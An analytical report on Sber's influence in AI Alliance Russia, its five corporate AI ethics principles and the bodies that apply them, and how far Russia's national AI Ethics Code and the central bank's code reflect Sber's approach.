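# Sber's role in AI Alliance Russia and its corporate AI ethics principles

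## Sber's place in the Alliance: founding, posts and limits

Sber is the group of companies around Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Sber is also one of the country's main developers of artificial intelligence. Tens of millions of people use its AI-powered financial, retail and digital services, according to the technology news site TNGlobal, and it built its own language model, GigaChat, from scratch. In October 2025 Sberbank created a separate unit for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). The bank hired Anton Frolov, a former chief technology officer of the internet company VK, to run it, according to Interfax's *Sberbank creating unit for developing generative AI, will be headed by Frolov* (2025).

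AI Alliance Russia is an association of companies founded in November 2019. Its six founders were Sber, the search company Yandex, Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a sovereign fund. On its website, the Alliance calls itself the "primary driving force" behind AI in the country. It collects examples of AI use in business, ranks universities, runs school contests and looks after Russia's national AI Ethics Code, a voluntary document that companies began signing in October 2021. Sber had adopted its own AI ethics principles some months earlier, so its influence in the Alliance matters, but that influence is harder to establish than the number of Sber names around the association would suggest.

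The National Strategy, Russia's plan for developing AI until 2030, underlies both the Alliance and the Code. President Vladimir Putin enacted it by decree on 10 October 2019, a month before the Alliance was formed. Its six objectives cover research, software, data, hardware, trained people (with better public information), and a system of rules for the use of AI. The government has since updated the strategy and intends to do so again soon. The strategy's key target is now an economic effect of 11.2 trillion roubles, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said in Moskva News Agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*.

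### The founding in November 2019

Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference. TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO* reports that Gref named the six members and invited any other company to join, "from major to small ones". The Ministry of Economic Development would be in charge on the state's side, and Maxim Akimov, then a deputy prime minister, would be the partner in government.

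The companies signed the founding agreement at the same forum. According to TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*, they said they wanted leading positions on world AI markets, and they planned to work together on rules for driverless transport. The trade news site EWDN, citing the business daily Vedomosti, adds that they would draw up common principles for using data and help make new regulations. Rule-making was therefore one of the Alliance's aims from its first week, two years before the Code.

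The Alliance was not to be a legal entity, though it could set up companies, funds or partnerships for particular projects. Its members planned to contribute their own resources and seek private investment rather than ask for money from the state budget. bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) reported that RDIF would lead on financing and on selling Russian AI products abroad. MTS might contribute anonymised data from its 78 million customers.

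Sberbank's chief executive announced the Alliance to the public at a Sber event. Sber also brought substantial computing hardware. In the same week, it launched Christofari, a machine it had developed with the American chip company Nvidia. bne IntelliNews described it as the most powerful supercomputer in Russia, and the bank planned to rent out capacity on it from December. These contributions did not make Sber the owner of the Alliance.

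### The state's assignment to Sber

A good part of Sber's influence is independent of the Alliance. The clearest evidence is the Russian Ministry of Economic Development's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice on how the government planned to carry out the National Strategy. The government had signed an agreement of intent with Sberbank, under which the bank would prepare a "roadmap" for the whole field of AI for the government to approve. RDIF had a separate agreement on attracting investment. The notice mentions no such agreement with Yandex, Mail.ru Group, MTS or Gazprom Neft.

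On 23 November 2019, two weeks after the founding of the Alliance, a government resolution created a subcommittee on AI to coordinate ministries, business and science. Gref and the minister for economic development co-chaired it. Its tasks included helping to carry out the roadmap and implementing the government's agreement with Sberbank, Gref's own bank. The ministry also planned to build a centre for new technologies on Sberbank's platform, and the centre would draft approaches to regulating robotics.

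Kommersant (2021) was presumably referring to this roadmap arrangement when it called Sberbank the corporation "responsible" for the development of AI. The quotation marks are the newspaper's own, and the word reads better as shorthand for the arrangement than as a legal title. Still, it would not have fitted MTS. Sber has also contributed to later state plans. HSE University, a large Moscow university, carried out a foresight study with Sber to inform the government's unified programme of AI research.

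It is less clear how much of the 2019 arrangement still holds. The government's commission on digital development now has a subcommittee on AI, and Chernyshenko became its head in November 2026, according to Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026). This may or may not be the same body as in 2019, and Gref's co-chairmanship can't be assumed to be current.

The more important forum now is probably the presidential commission on AI, which Putin created in February 2026 to coordinate state bodies, the central bank and companies. Its members include representatives of Sber and Yandex. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of Putin's staff, and Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, chaired its second meeting in July, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Grigorenko left the government in October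 and became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. On 26 November Putin removed him from the commission and made Chernyshenko co-chair in his place, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026).

That move gave Sberbank a man who knows the state's AI policy from the inside, but it did not give Sberbank his seat. Sber also shares the presidential commission with other companies. In AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026), Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank said that the heads of the Alliance's member companies belong to the commission and lead its key working groups. This is the Alliance's own flattering description of its access, but it applies to the member companies as a group, not to Sber alone.

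### AI Journey

The Alliance does much of its public business at AI Journey, Sber's conference. After the 2019 announcement, eight more organisations joined the Code there in November 2021. At the 2024 conference, the Alliance presented a white paper on AI ethics, guidelines for robotics and a database of Russian research papers. In November 2025, eleven financial organisations, including Sber and several of its competitors, signed up there to a common method for measuring the money earned or saved by using AI.

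The conference also gives Sber regular access to the president. In December 2024, Putin toured the exhibition with Oreshkin and Gref before the plenary session and saw a presentation of Sber's products at the GigaChat stand, according to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Other members of the Alliance may also get time with him, but Sber gets it at its own event.

In Shanghai in July 2026, Vedyakhin proposed using the AI Journey conference for meetings of international organisations, including United Nations expert groups. He added that "new countries" traditionally join the Alliance there. He must have meant its international network, since the association itself consists of companies. The remarks appear in В городе N's *Александр Ведяхин предложил использовать конференцию AI Journey как международную площадку* (2026), a regional news item that reads much like a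 press release. It gives the 2025 attendance as more than a thousand people in the hall and millions online.

The host of an event chooses the dates, speakers and stands, which gives it real influence over what people notice. But hosting is weak evidence of who wrote the documents that the Alliance launches at the event, and some of them were clearly joint work.

### Who holds which post

Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, is the most senior Sber figure in the Alliance. He chairs its Supervisory Board, which consists of company representatives and appoints the Alliance's director. He held that post by March 2025, when the Alliance announced a new director, and still held it in July 2026.

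The date he became chairman is not public, and neither is the name of any predecessor. He was speaking for the Alliance by November 2023, when he announced at AI Journey its plans for common measures of how well machine-learning models perform (AI Alliance Russia, *AI Alliance has announced its intentions to focus on the development*). In February 2024 he explained why the Alliance needed a Science Council. Both announcements give only his Sberbank title. He may already have been chairman, or a senior Sberbank executive may have been able to speak for the association without holding its top post. The second possibility would reveal more about Sber's role in the Alliance.

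Yandex, Sber's most obvious rival in Russian AI, holds a substantial post in the Alliance. Its director for AI development, Alexander Krainov, chairs the Science Council and also sits on the Supervisory Board. The council is meant to bring together researchers' views and recommend how to support their work. Skoltech (2024), a technical university near Moscow with three researchers on the council, said the Alliance looked for research supervisors whose students had published at major AI conferences, and also considered teaching and public projects.

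Other members also have roles in the Alliance. It has six industry clubs, for finance, farming, transport, telecoms and IT, healthcare, and construction. Rostelecom chairs the telecoms and IT club, which first met in April 2026 and is supposed to give that industry a common position on AI. Artem Petrov, who runs the technology arm of the food producer Rusagro, sits on the Supervisory Board. In November 2026, Alfa-Bank, a competitor of Sberbank, and the Alliance announced a working group on model risk, which is roughly the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused (Vedomosti, *Альфа-Банк и Альянс в сфере ИИ создают рабочую группу*, 2026).

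The Alliance's members were already sharing the work in 2020. AI Alliance Russia's press release *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (1 December 2020) covers the first meeting of the Alliance's council after it registered as an association, a legal form the founders had initially done without. MTS specialists were running the work on data. Gazprom Neft presented a study of more than 600 courses at 80 universities, to which Sberbank and three other founders had contributed. The following spring, the Alliance announced a platform to connect AI teams with investors. In EWDN's *Russia’s AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform* (2021), RDIF's chief executive, Kirill Dmitriev, spoke for the project alongside the Alliance's director.

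The director runs the association from day to day, but the available sources do not show whether either of the first two directors came from Sber. Kirill Bulatov was director in late 2020 and in March 2021, and the Alliance's announcements from those years do not give his previous employer. N. V. Maltseva signed as director on AI Alliance Russia's *Политика обработки персональных данных* (2022) in August 2022 and on its *Personal data processing policy* (2024) in September 2024. Her signatures show roughly when she held the post, but not where she worked before.

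The Alliance's third director came from the state. Valeria Vorobyova, whom the Supervisory Board approved in March 2025, had headed the Department of Strategic Development and Innovation at the Ministry of Economic Development since 2022, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025). There she oversaw the National Strategy and the federal AI project. The ministry that Gref named as the Alliance's supervisor in 2019 thus later provided its director. She holds the rank of Second-Class State Counselor, a senior grade in the federal civil service, and received a presidential certificate of honour in December 2025, as AI Alliance Russia's *CEO of the AI Alliance Awarded a Certificate of Honor* (2025) reports. Although a board with a Sberbank chairman approved her, her background is in the ministry, so her appointment is hard to reconcile with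 a view of the Alliance as either a Sber subsidiary or an independent business club.

### What "leading member" can mean

Calling Sber the Alliance's leading member could mean that it sets the agenda, holds the main posts, provides the most money or has formal control. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The Alliance's posts are well documented, and the record shows Sber at the top of a structure in which others hold real positions. The evidence on the agenda comes from AI Journey and the Alliance's own news page. The page carries seven items from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, six of which feature Vedyakhin. One, AI Alliance Russia's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026), is about software agents that negotiate with one another on behalf of companies. Another describes Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as the highlight of the Russian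 exhibition. In February the page also ran a summary of Sberbank's research results for the year. Talking to journalists is part of a chairman's job, and Vedyakhin used one of the Shanghai interviews to praise open models from Yandex and T-Bank. But a reader who knew the Alliance only from that page would have trouble distinguishing it from Sber.

Little is public about the Alliance's funding. The founders' 2019 promise to use their own resources is the last public statement on who pays, and the Alliance's website has no fee scale or accounts. Sber's visible help is in kind. Sber organised an international AI contest for young people with the Alliance as co-organiser, the national school team trained on Sber's corporate campus in 2026, and Sberbank hosted a conference that July for the heads of 65 universities. Sber could certainly afford to pay more than the other members, but it is unclear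 whether it does. AI Alliance Russia, citing public data and company reports, puts the yearly effect of AI at Sber at 475 billion roubles, against a few billion to tens of billions at other large companies.

It is unclear how much formal control Sber has over the Alliance. The Alliance's data-processing policies cite a charter, but a search for the text found only the charters of other bodies. The charter is not necessarily secret, but without it we don't know how the Supervisory Board votes, whether the chairman has a casting vote, or whether a founder can block a decision. The Alliance had 17 member companies in March 2025. The others could outvote Sber if each company has one vote, but Sber might never lose a vote if votes depend on contributions or founders have special rights.

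## Sber's five AI ethics principles and the bodies that apply them

In early 2021, Sberbank's executive board approved five ethical principles for developing and using AI across the group. The exact day is uncertain, but it was no later than 2 March, when Banks.am published the earliest known report, *Sber becomes one of Russia’s first business groups to set AI ethics* (2021), citing the bank's press centre. PLUSworld's *Sber developed AI ethics principles* (2021) followed the next morning with the full text in English.

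Before the national Code appeared that October, the only Russian companies with AI ethics rules were Sberbank, Yandex and the software company ABBYY, according to Kommersant.

Most of Sber's list had already appeared in a talk Vedyakhin gave, apparently in October 2020, calling for a universal agreement on AI ethics. Mondo Visione, a financial news site, reports his five requirements: algorithms must be controllable and manageable, interpretable and traceable, stable and reliable, honest, and unbiased. The board kept his order and most of his words, but replaced "honest" with "responsible" and "interpretable and traceable" with "transparency and predictability". The second change arguably weakened the requirement, since a system can behave predictably even if nobody can trace how it reaches a decision.

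### What each principle commits Sber to

**Secure AI** contains the firmest promise of the five principles, that Sber "does not allow" AI systems to get out of control or harm people. A single harmful error would break this rule if it were taken literally. In the preceding sentence, however, Sber makes the softer claim that its AI is safe and controllable "to the fullest extent possible". Sber defines neither harm nor loss of control, so it is unclear whether a wrongly refused loan would count. An outsider might notice a serious accident but would have no way to learn of a near miss. Sber adds that its AI must have the confidence of clients, employees and society. A survey could measure that confidence, but Sber sets no target for it.

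Under the **explainable AI** principle, Sber accepts responsibility for its use of AI systems. It only "strives" for maximum transparency, internal control and predictability. It makes firm commitments about data, undertaking to obey the law, keep data safe and never use AI to process personal or corporate information illegally. A regulator or court could check whether Sber keeps these commitments, but the law already requires most of them.

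Despite the principle's label, Sber does not promise to explain anything to customers. It could largely meet the principle with internal records that no borrower sees. This matters because Sber now relies heavily on its models. In Sberbank's *Annual Report* for 2023, Gref wrote that AI made 100% of the group's retail lending decisions. Sber was also using new neural networks to assess credit risk, and these are usually harder to explain than a traditional scorecard with a few weighted questions.

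Sber again uses firm wording for **reliable AI**. It "ensures" that its systems work stably and maintains the equipment they need, but it gives no maximum error rate or testing schedule. The nearest public figure covers Sber's IT as a whole and does not show how often AI models failed. In 2023 Sber halved the number of incidents that affected clients, while making 40% more changes to its systems than the year before.

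Sber also made its broadest promise under this heading, guaranteeing all human rights and freedoms at the "highest level" when it uses AI. It attached no procedure to that promise. Sberbank stated in its *Sber Impact Report for 2021* that it had confirmed no human rights violations through its reporting channels that year. People use those channels to report breaches of the bank's general ethics code, so the lack of confirmed violations does not mean its AI systems were checked.

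**Responsible AI** is mostly about customer service. Sber promises to focus on the needs of clients and employees, to use AI to improve "customer experience" and to treat all concerns about the technology responsibly. It does not name anyone accountable for bad decisions or set a deadline for replying to complaints. This would be adequate for a banking app, but Sber's AI is also used in clinics, where "customer experience" is a poor guide to what a diagnostic tool should do when the evidence is unclear. Sber's AI laboratory worked with SberMedAI and the Moscow government on a digital assistant for doctors, which analyses two years of a patient's health records to help with diagnosis. By the end of 2023, all of Moscow's polyclinics for adults and adolescents had it.

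**Fair AI** consists of two general sentences. In the first, Sber declares that it uses AI fairly, objectively and "on a level playing field". The second is about benefiting human development. Sber is "committed to ensuring" this benefit in PLUSworld's translation, but only "strives" for it in EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*. Neither version includes a test of fairness or a list of protected groups. An outside researcher would need approval and error rates for different groups of customers to check whether Sber follows the principle, and nothing in it obliges Sber to publish them.

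Other Sber documents are more specific about discrimination than its AI principles. Sberbank's *Code of Corporate Ethics and Business Conduct*, its general rulebook for staff, rejects discrimination by age, sex, gender, ethnicity, race, political or religious views, health, and social and economic status. The list appears in a section on relations within the bank and ends with a reference to work performance, so it mainly concerns the treatment of employees. For customers, the 2021 impact report lists the narrower right of equal access to financial services.

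### Binding inside the group, optional outside it

All companies in the group must follow the AI principles. This requirement is stricter than the staff rulebook, which group companies in other territories may adapt to local laws and cultures. But the published text sets no penalty for a company that ignores the AI principles, and its vague wording leaves each company considerable discretion even over mandatory rules.

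In a statement released with the principles, Gref said that Sber had studied the best practice abroad but had still not found answers to several ethical problems. He promised to improve the text and take experts' opinions into account. He also said that Sber did not consider its principles perfect and, in EWDN's version, that "we are not imposing them on anyone outside our group".

Gref's statement is good evidence of how Sber wanted people to see its principles in March 2021. It is weaker evidence of what Sber hoped would happen next, because months earlier Vedyakhin had offered nearly the same headings as the basis for a universal agreement. The two positions are compatible if Sber wanted others to accept the headings but not necessarily its wording. Still, Gref's statement makes it hard to argue that Sber openly presented its text as a national template.

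### The working group

Sber formed a working group on AI ethics under its environmental, social and governance (ESG) committee to put the principles into practice. The working group considers disputed ethical questions, encourages ethical conduct among staff, and monitors how well the principles work and how the public sees them. When it receives a request from inside the company, it also examines the risks of using AI and assesses the likely effects together with Sber's Risk Committee.

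The ESG committee is a useful place for such a body because it coordinates the bank's departments, regional banks and subsidiaries. It met eight times in 2021. A first deputy chairman of the executive board oversaw the ESG strategy that year. Sberbank does not name this person in its impact report, but Vedyakhin held that title.

The same report shows little sign of the working group, which is missing from the chart of bodies responsible for ESG. None of the 23 ESG topics that Sber ranked by importance has AI in its name. The closest are "Development of Digital and Technological Solutions" and "Information Security and Data Protection". Organisation charts often leave out small bodies, so the group may well have been active, but AI ethics does not seem to have been a prominent part of Sber's ESG work in the year it adopted the principles.

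### An invented case: one region's loan applicants

Suppose a Sber credit-scoring model approves 70% of loan applicants nationally but only 55% in one region. The model and figures are invented, but the steps follow the working group's published tasks.

Someone inside Sber would first have to notice the difference and raise it. The working group examines risks at the request of an "internal customer", which here could be the retail lending department. A rejected applicant has no stated right to bring the case. Sber has whistleblowing hotlines that are open to outsiders, and staff must report infringements of customers' rights, but no published rule requires such reports to be passed to the working group.

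If the lending department did ask for a review, the working group and the Risk Committee would need to find out why the approval rates differ. People in the region may have lower incomes or larger debts, so the reviewers could compare applicants with the same income, debts and repayment history. If the gap disappears, applicants' finances explain it, but if a gap of five percentage points remains, the model may be using location or a proxy for it, such as the applicant's employer.

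The lenders might then reply that borrowers from this region really have defaulted more often, even at the same income, and that the model is therefore accurate. Others could object that a careful borrower is paying for the neighbours' defaults. This is the kind of disputed question that the working group exists to consider, and there are at least two defensible answers:

- **The same cut-off everywhere.** Sber rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. People with the same predicted risk get the same answer, but the region keeps its lower approval rate.
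- **The same approval rate everywhere.** Sber relaxes the cut-off in the region until 70% of its applicants pass. It might then accept someone there with a 13% risk and reject someone elsewhere with an 11% risk.

The phrase "on a level playing field" probably fits the first answer better, but it doesn't rule out the second. The staff rulebook wouldn't resolve the question either, even if Sber applied its list to borrowers. The list includes ethnicity but not region, and where an ethnic group is concentrated in one region, a model that uses region can treat people differently by ethnicity without using ethnicity as an input.

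The published procedure ends there, with no voting rule, deadline or appeal. The working group is responsible for implementing the principles, which suggests some authority, but it is unclear whether it could order the lending department to withdraw the model or only advise it to. The group would monitor the results but have no duty to publish them or tell the rejected applicants. The stakes in a real case would be high, since Sber had 39.4% of Russia's consumer lending and 55.9% of its mortgage lending in 2023.

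### The ethics committee and the Human-Centered AI Center

By November 2021, Vedyakhin was describing the bank's AI ethics committee as one of its most difficult committees, Kommersant reported. He said large corporations had lost clients and seen their share prices fall because of ethical problems with adopting AI. His description of the committee suggests that it dealt with real disagreements, though the newspaper gives no example. The commercial risks he cited give Sber a motive to take such a committee seriously even without a law.

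It isn't clear whether this committee was the working group from March under another name. Sber had just signed the national Code, which gave signatories two months to appoint an ethics officer or set up an internal commission. To meet this requirement, the bank may have created a new body or upgraded the old one.

A third body, the Human-Centered AI Center, existed by January 2025. In a publication on the Code's website, Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues (2025) list Andrey Neznamov as the centre's chief operating officer, Sofia Fokina as a manager and Irina Cheremnykh as an analyst. The website's page on the *AI Ethics Advisory Council* lists Fokina as head of the centre. The centre's name matches Sber's strategy to 2026, in which Gref promised to make Sber a "human-centric company".

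Most public information about the centre concerns work outside Sber, such as the posts Neznamov and Fokina hold in the Commission that runs the national Code. A search found no founding date for the centre, no statement that it can review or block a Sber product, and no account of how it relates to the bank's earlier centre for AI regulation. The centre is newer and more visible than the working group, but that does not show that it took over the group's duties.

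### Missing records

The same search found no revised version of the principles, which Gref had promised to improve. It also found no list of members for the working group or the ethics committee, no case that either had decided, and no AI system that Sber had changed or stopped on ethical grounds. Sber publishes a great deal, so the search may have missed documents that contain some of this.

The section on AI development in Sberbank's 2023 annual report covers its new models, research papers, school lessons, regional projects and support for the national Code. It doesn't mention the bank's own principles or any body that applies them, though it would have been a natural place to do so. Sber launched GigaChat that same year. The 2021 principles have nothing specific on generated text or images, so a language model that invents facts about a customer would fall under the general promises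 of reliability and safety.

The evidence shows that Sber adopted rules and assigned people to apply them. Without records of cases, outsiders can't tell whether those people regularly change products or rarely meet.

### The central bank's code for finance

The Bank of Russia, which regulates Sber, has since issued its own recommendations. *Five principles for using AI* (2025), published on 9 July, announces an AI ethics code for financial institutions based on human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. According to its covering letter, the central bank wrote the code after studying how lenders, other financial firms and payment companies develop and use AI. As the country's largest bank, Sberbank was presumably among the lenders studied, but that doesn't show that Sber's principles shaped the code.

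The code is advisory. Kuznetsov (2025), in the banking journal *Bankovskoye Obozreniye*, describes it as a set of general guidelines and contrasts Russia's "soft" approach with the European Union's AI Act. In a reply to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Russia's central bank cited the code as an example of how it promotes responsible use of AI.

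Although voluntary, the code is more concrete than Sber's principles on some points. Under the code, financial institutions should tell clients when they are dealing with AI, let them refuse, and regularly check the quality of their AI. Sber's 2021 text has no equivalent of the first two recommendations, and it promises reliability but not regular checks.

The central bank sent its code to financial institutions, but it is unclear whether Sber has formally joined. If the right to refuse covers credit decisions as well as chatbots, a bank that joins and lets AI make every retail lending decision would need to give some applicants a human decision-maker.

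## How far the national Code reflects Sber's approach

Sber's principles predate the national Code, but not the request behind it. In November 2019, at the conference where the Alliance's founders signed their agreement, Putin suggested that companies and "the professional community" draw up moral rules for interaction between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*. About eleven months later, Vedyakhin gave the talk that contains the earliest known version of Sber's principles.

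Putin returned to the subject in December 2020, when he discussed the risks of AI and the importance of a "moral-ethical code", according to CNA (2020), an American research organisation. Officials treated this as an assignment. HSE University reported that, at the signing, Chernyshenko said Putin had entrusted the AI community with writing a code and that the finished text fully met his request.

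The president had already asked for a national code when Sber's board approved its five principles in early 2021. Sber may have influenced the code by writing its principles first. It may also have written them because it knew a national code was coming.

### Who drafted the Code

Published accounts name much the same bodies, each of which had a reason to claim some credit, but disagree about who led the work. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* names three joint authors: the Alliance, the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center, a government research body. The AI Alliance's announcement of the signing presents the Alliance as the developer, with support from the ministry, the Analytical Center and the presidential administration. HSE University says its own experts also helped draft the code.

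Public discussion of the Code came late. In AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021), dated 16 September, forty days before the signing, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova describes a round table in the upper house of parliament as one of the first public discussions of the text. The Civic Chamber (a state advisory body) and the non-profit Digital Economy also held discussions.

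It is unclear how many people shaped the wording. AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, a set of slides for possible signatories, puts the number of experts consulted at more than 1,000. Chernyshenko said that about 500 had taken part in developing the Code. The two figures may count different kinds of involvement, such as attending a discussion or drafting a clause, but neither comes with a list of the experts or of the changes they obtained.

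The Alliance's six founders signed the Code on 26 October 2021 at a forum on AI ethics in Moscow, along with other companies and research organisations.

### Six principles without legal force

AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, the English version of the text, has six principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect the interests and rights of people, both collectively and as individuals.
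2. Those who create and use AI must be conscious of their responsibility.
3. Humans always bear responsibility for the consequences of using AI.
4. People should use AI for its intended purpose and introduce it where it will do good.
5. The interests of developing AI rank above the interests of competition.
6. Information about the level, capabilities and risks of AI should be as open and truthful as possible.

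The rules under these headings apply to "AI actors", the Code's term for anyone who takes part in an AI system's life cycle. They include developers, data suppliers, operators, customers and the officials who write rules for AI. Foreign companies also count if they serve people in Russia. The Code covers only civilian AI, and only questions that Russian law and technical regulations leave open.

Joining is voluntary, and the text contains no penalties. State bodies may consider membership when deciding whom to support, which is a mild incentive to join. Chernyshenko told Kommersant that the government was not considering compulsory rules, at least until it saw direct risks of ethical violations. Ruslan Ibragimov, a vice-president of MTS, expected the Code to gain legal weight gradually. He argued in the same newspaper supplement that if enough companies applied the Code, its rules could become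 business customs, which are a source of law. The Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website still describes the document as non-binding.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the main provisions, with the Code's clause numbers in brackets.

| Subject | Sber's principles | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI is as controllable as possible | Human supervision that depends on the system's purpose, with power to cancel important decisions where reasonable (3.1) |
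| Harm | Sber does not allow AI to harm people | No use of AI for the purpose of harming people, property or the environment (2.4) |
| Transparency | Sber strives for transparency and predictability | Transparent use of AI (3.1) and credible information for users about harm, benefits and limits (6.1) |
| Personal data | Obey the law and keep data secure | The same, plus new methods against unauthorised access and representative datasets (2.6) |
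| Responsibility | Sber answers for its use of AI | A person or organisation always answers (3.2), in proportion to the damage and its own role (2.2) |
| Fairness | Fair and objective use, on equal terms | Checks against intentional discrimination, and a list of characteristics (1.4) |
| Human autonomy | Nothing specific | Protect free will, choice and cognitive abilities (1.2) |
| Telling people they face an AI | Nothing | Encouraged where rights or critical areas of life are at stake (2.5) |
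| "Strong" AI | Nothing | State control over its use (2.9) |
| Competition | Nothing | Development of AI comes first (5) |
| Nation and tradition | Nothing | Preserve traditions (1.1) and build a national school of AI (5.3) |
| Force | Mandatory for every group company | Voluntary |
| Risk committee | Joint reviews with the working group | No equivalent, though the Code encourages risk assessment (1.5) |

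On a generous count, about half of the 23 clauses under the Code's six principles have some counterpart in Sber's text. But the two documents mostly share subjects rather than requirements.

Drafters who started from Sber's text would have had to drop its firmest promise, the one on harm. Read literally, that promise covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Clause 2.4 of the Code protects more things, including property and the environment, but applies only to using AI "for the purpose of" causing harm. If a diagnostic system gives a doctor bad advice because of a software error, nobody has broken that clause. Clause 2.3, on precautions, might apply if the result was "morally unacceptable" and the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

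Responsibility is a similar case. Under clause 3.2 of the Code, which covers liability, AI actors should not hand moral choices to a machine, and a person or legal entity must always answer for the consequences. The closest match in Sber's text is one sentence under explainable AI, since Sber's responsible AI principle is mostly about customer service.

The two texts are most alike on data, where both largely restate a duty to obey the law. They also share a gap on transparency, since neither gives a rejected borrower the right to an explanation of the decision. Clause 3.1 does, however, provide for a human to cancel "socially and legally significant decisions" where this is reasonable.

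### What the Code adds

Some of the additions would directly affect Sber's business. Clause 2.5 of the Code encourages AI actors to tell users they are dealing with AI when it affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and to let them end the interaction. Sber's own principles contain no such commitment, which suggests that the Code is not simply a longer version of Sber's text.

Other additions look more like the state's concerns. Clause 2.9 places the use of "strong" AI, meaning a universal system rather than one built for particular tasks, under state control. At the forum where companies signed the Code, Alexander Osadchuk, a research official at the Defence Ministry, called for "guaranteed control" over the development of such systems. His speech came too late to shape the clause, and the Code excludes military uses, but his remark shows that the issue worried the Defence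 Ministry. The opening clause on preserving the traditions of nations and peoples also does not obviously come from a company.

The clauses under Principle 5 mostly encourage honest comparisons between systems, shared information about critical vulnerabilities and better access to data, although its title could be read as a request for relief from competition law. Clause 5.3 also lists hackathons, school contests and efforts to attract Russian venture capital. This part of the Code reads like the Alliance's own work programme, so if it reflects any member's interests, it reflects RDIF's at least as much as Sber's.

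### Discrimination and the exemption for segmentation

Clause 1.4 is the best candidate for a rule that a bank would want. It requires AI actors to check that algorithms and data do not intentionally discriminate, and encourages methods that detect discrimination by race, nationality, sex, political views, religion, age, social and economic status, or private life. It ends with an exemption in brackets, which the English version garbles but the Russian original states more clearly. Under this exemption, rules that an AI actor openly declares for different groups of users, segmented by such characteristics, do not count as discrimination.

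A lender might announce that applicants over 70 can borrow for at most five years. Although age is on the Code's list, this is not discrimination under the Code because the lender has declared the rule openly. Read literally, the exemption for openly declared rules covers every listed characteristic, even race, though Russian law would still apply.

A credit model might instead learn from old data to offer older people shorter loans, without anyone at the bank intending it. The bank has declared nothing, so the exemption does not apply. But the duty at the start of the clause covers only intentional discrimination, so the bank has failed only to follow the softer recommendation to look for bias. In both cases, clause 1.4 causes the lender little difficulty.

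The exemption would suit Sber, but that does not show who wrote it, because other companies would also have reason to keep ordinary customer segmentation outside the definition of discrimination. Mobile operators such as MTS can offer special tariffs to pensioners or students, and Yandex and VK sell advertising aimed at people of a particular age or sex.

The recommendation in clause 1.4 to look for bias resembles something Krainov of Yandex said at the forum. He warned that a name or phone number could accidentally end up in a model's data and reveal a person's nationality, even if the developer had no prejudice. He wanted tools that check a model's decisions for possible discrimination.

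### The evidence that Sber shaped the text

The best evidence that the Code reflects Sber's approach is the role of Andrey Neznamov, managing director of Sber's centre for AI regulation, who also headed the Alliance's "Regulatory" working group in September 2021. He spoke about the Code at the Federation Council and, according to AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber*, set out its main principles. The head of a regulatory working group would normally have a strong say over drafts, and people who explain a text in public have often helped to write it. Neither is certain here, since no published account attributes particular clauses to him or to Sber.

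Vedyakhin said at the signing that Sberbank "had considerably contributed" to the Code. As a senior Sberbank executive, he was in a position to know but also had an interest in saying so. In the same announcement, Vyacheslav Nikolaev, the head of MTS, spoke of sharing his company's expertise, and RDIF's Anatoly Braverman referred to "joint drafting". Kommersant, which had less reason to favour any of the participants, named the Alliance and the Analytical Center as the drafters and mentioned only Sberbank among the Alliance's members. This suggests Sber stood out, although the newspaper linked this to the bank's general assignment from the state and did not describe its work on the text.

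The Code also relies on internal ethics bodies, as Sber does. But France's 2018 AI strategy had already recommended ethics committees in companies, as Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, notes in *Принципы разработки технологий искусственного интеллекта и их правовое закрепление в России и за рубежом*.

Sber had AI ethics rules before the national Code, but so did Yandex and ABBYY, and Yandex was also in the Alliance. The timing is therefore also weaker evidence of Sber's influence than it seems. A fair test would compare the Code with all three companies' rules, because comparing it with Sber's alone cannot show whether Yandex's were just as similar.

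### Other contributors and the missing drafts

Krainov is the only participant known to have explained why a particular passage is in the Code. He argued that a company with a dominant position must not discriminate against even a very small group of users. If AI infringes their rights, the company should stop using it, even if most people benefit. He said the drafters added the protection of each individual to the Code for this reason. He did not say who proposed it, but the account comes from Yandex, not Sber, and concerns the Code's first principle.

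Ibragimov is another likely contributor. HSE University, where he was director of legal research in addition to his post at MTS, says he took part in developing the Code at the Alliance. While the drafting was under way, Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021) published an article in the law journal *Zakon* proposing a regulatory framework for AI that combined ethics, law and technical standards. Sber was therefore not the only member with a lawyer who had thought about AI regulation. Ibragimov described the Code generously, saying that it "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of risks. Clause 1.5 only welcomes outside assessors for critical systems in special cases, provided that they do not endanger trade secrets.

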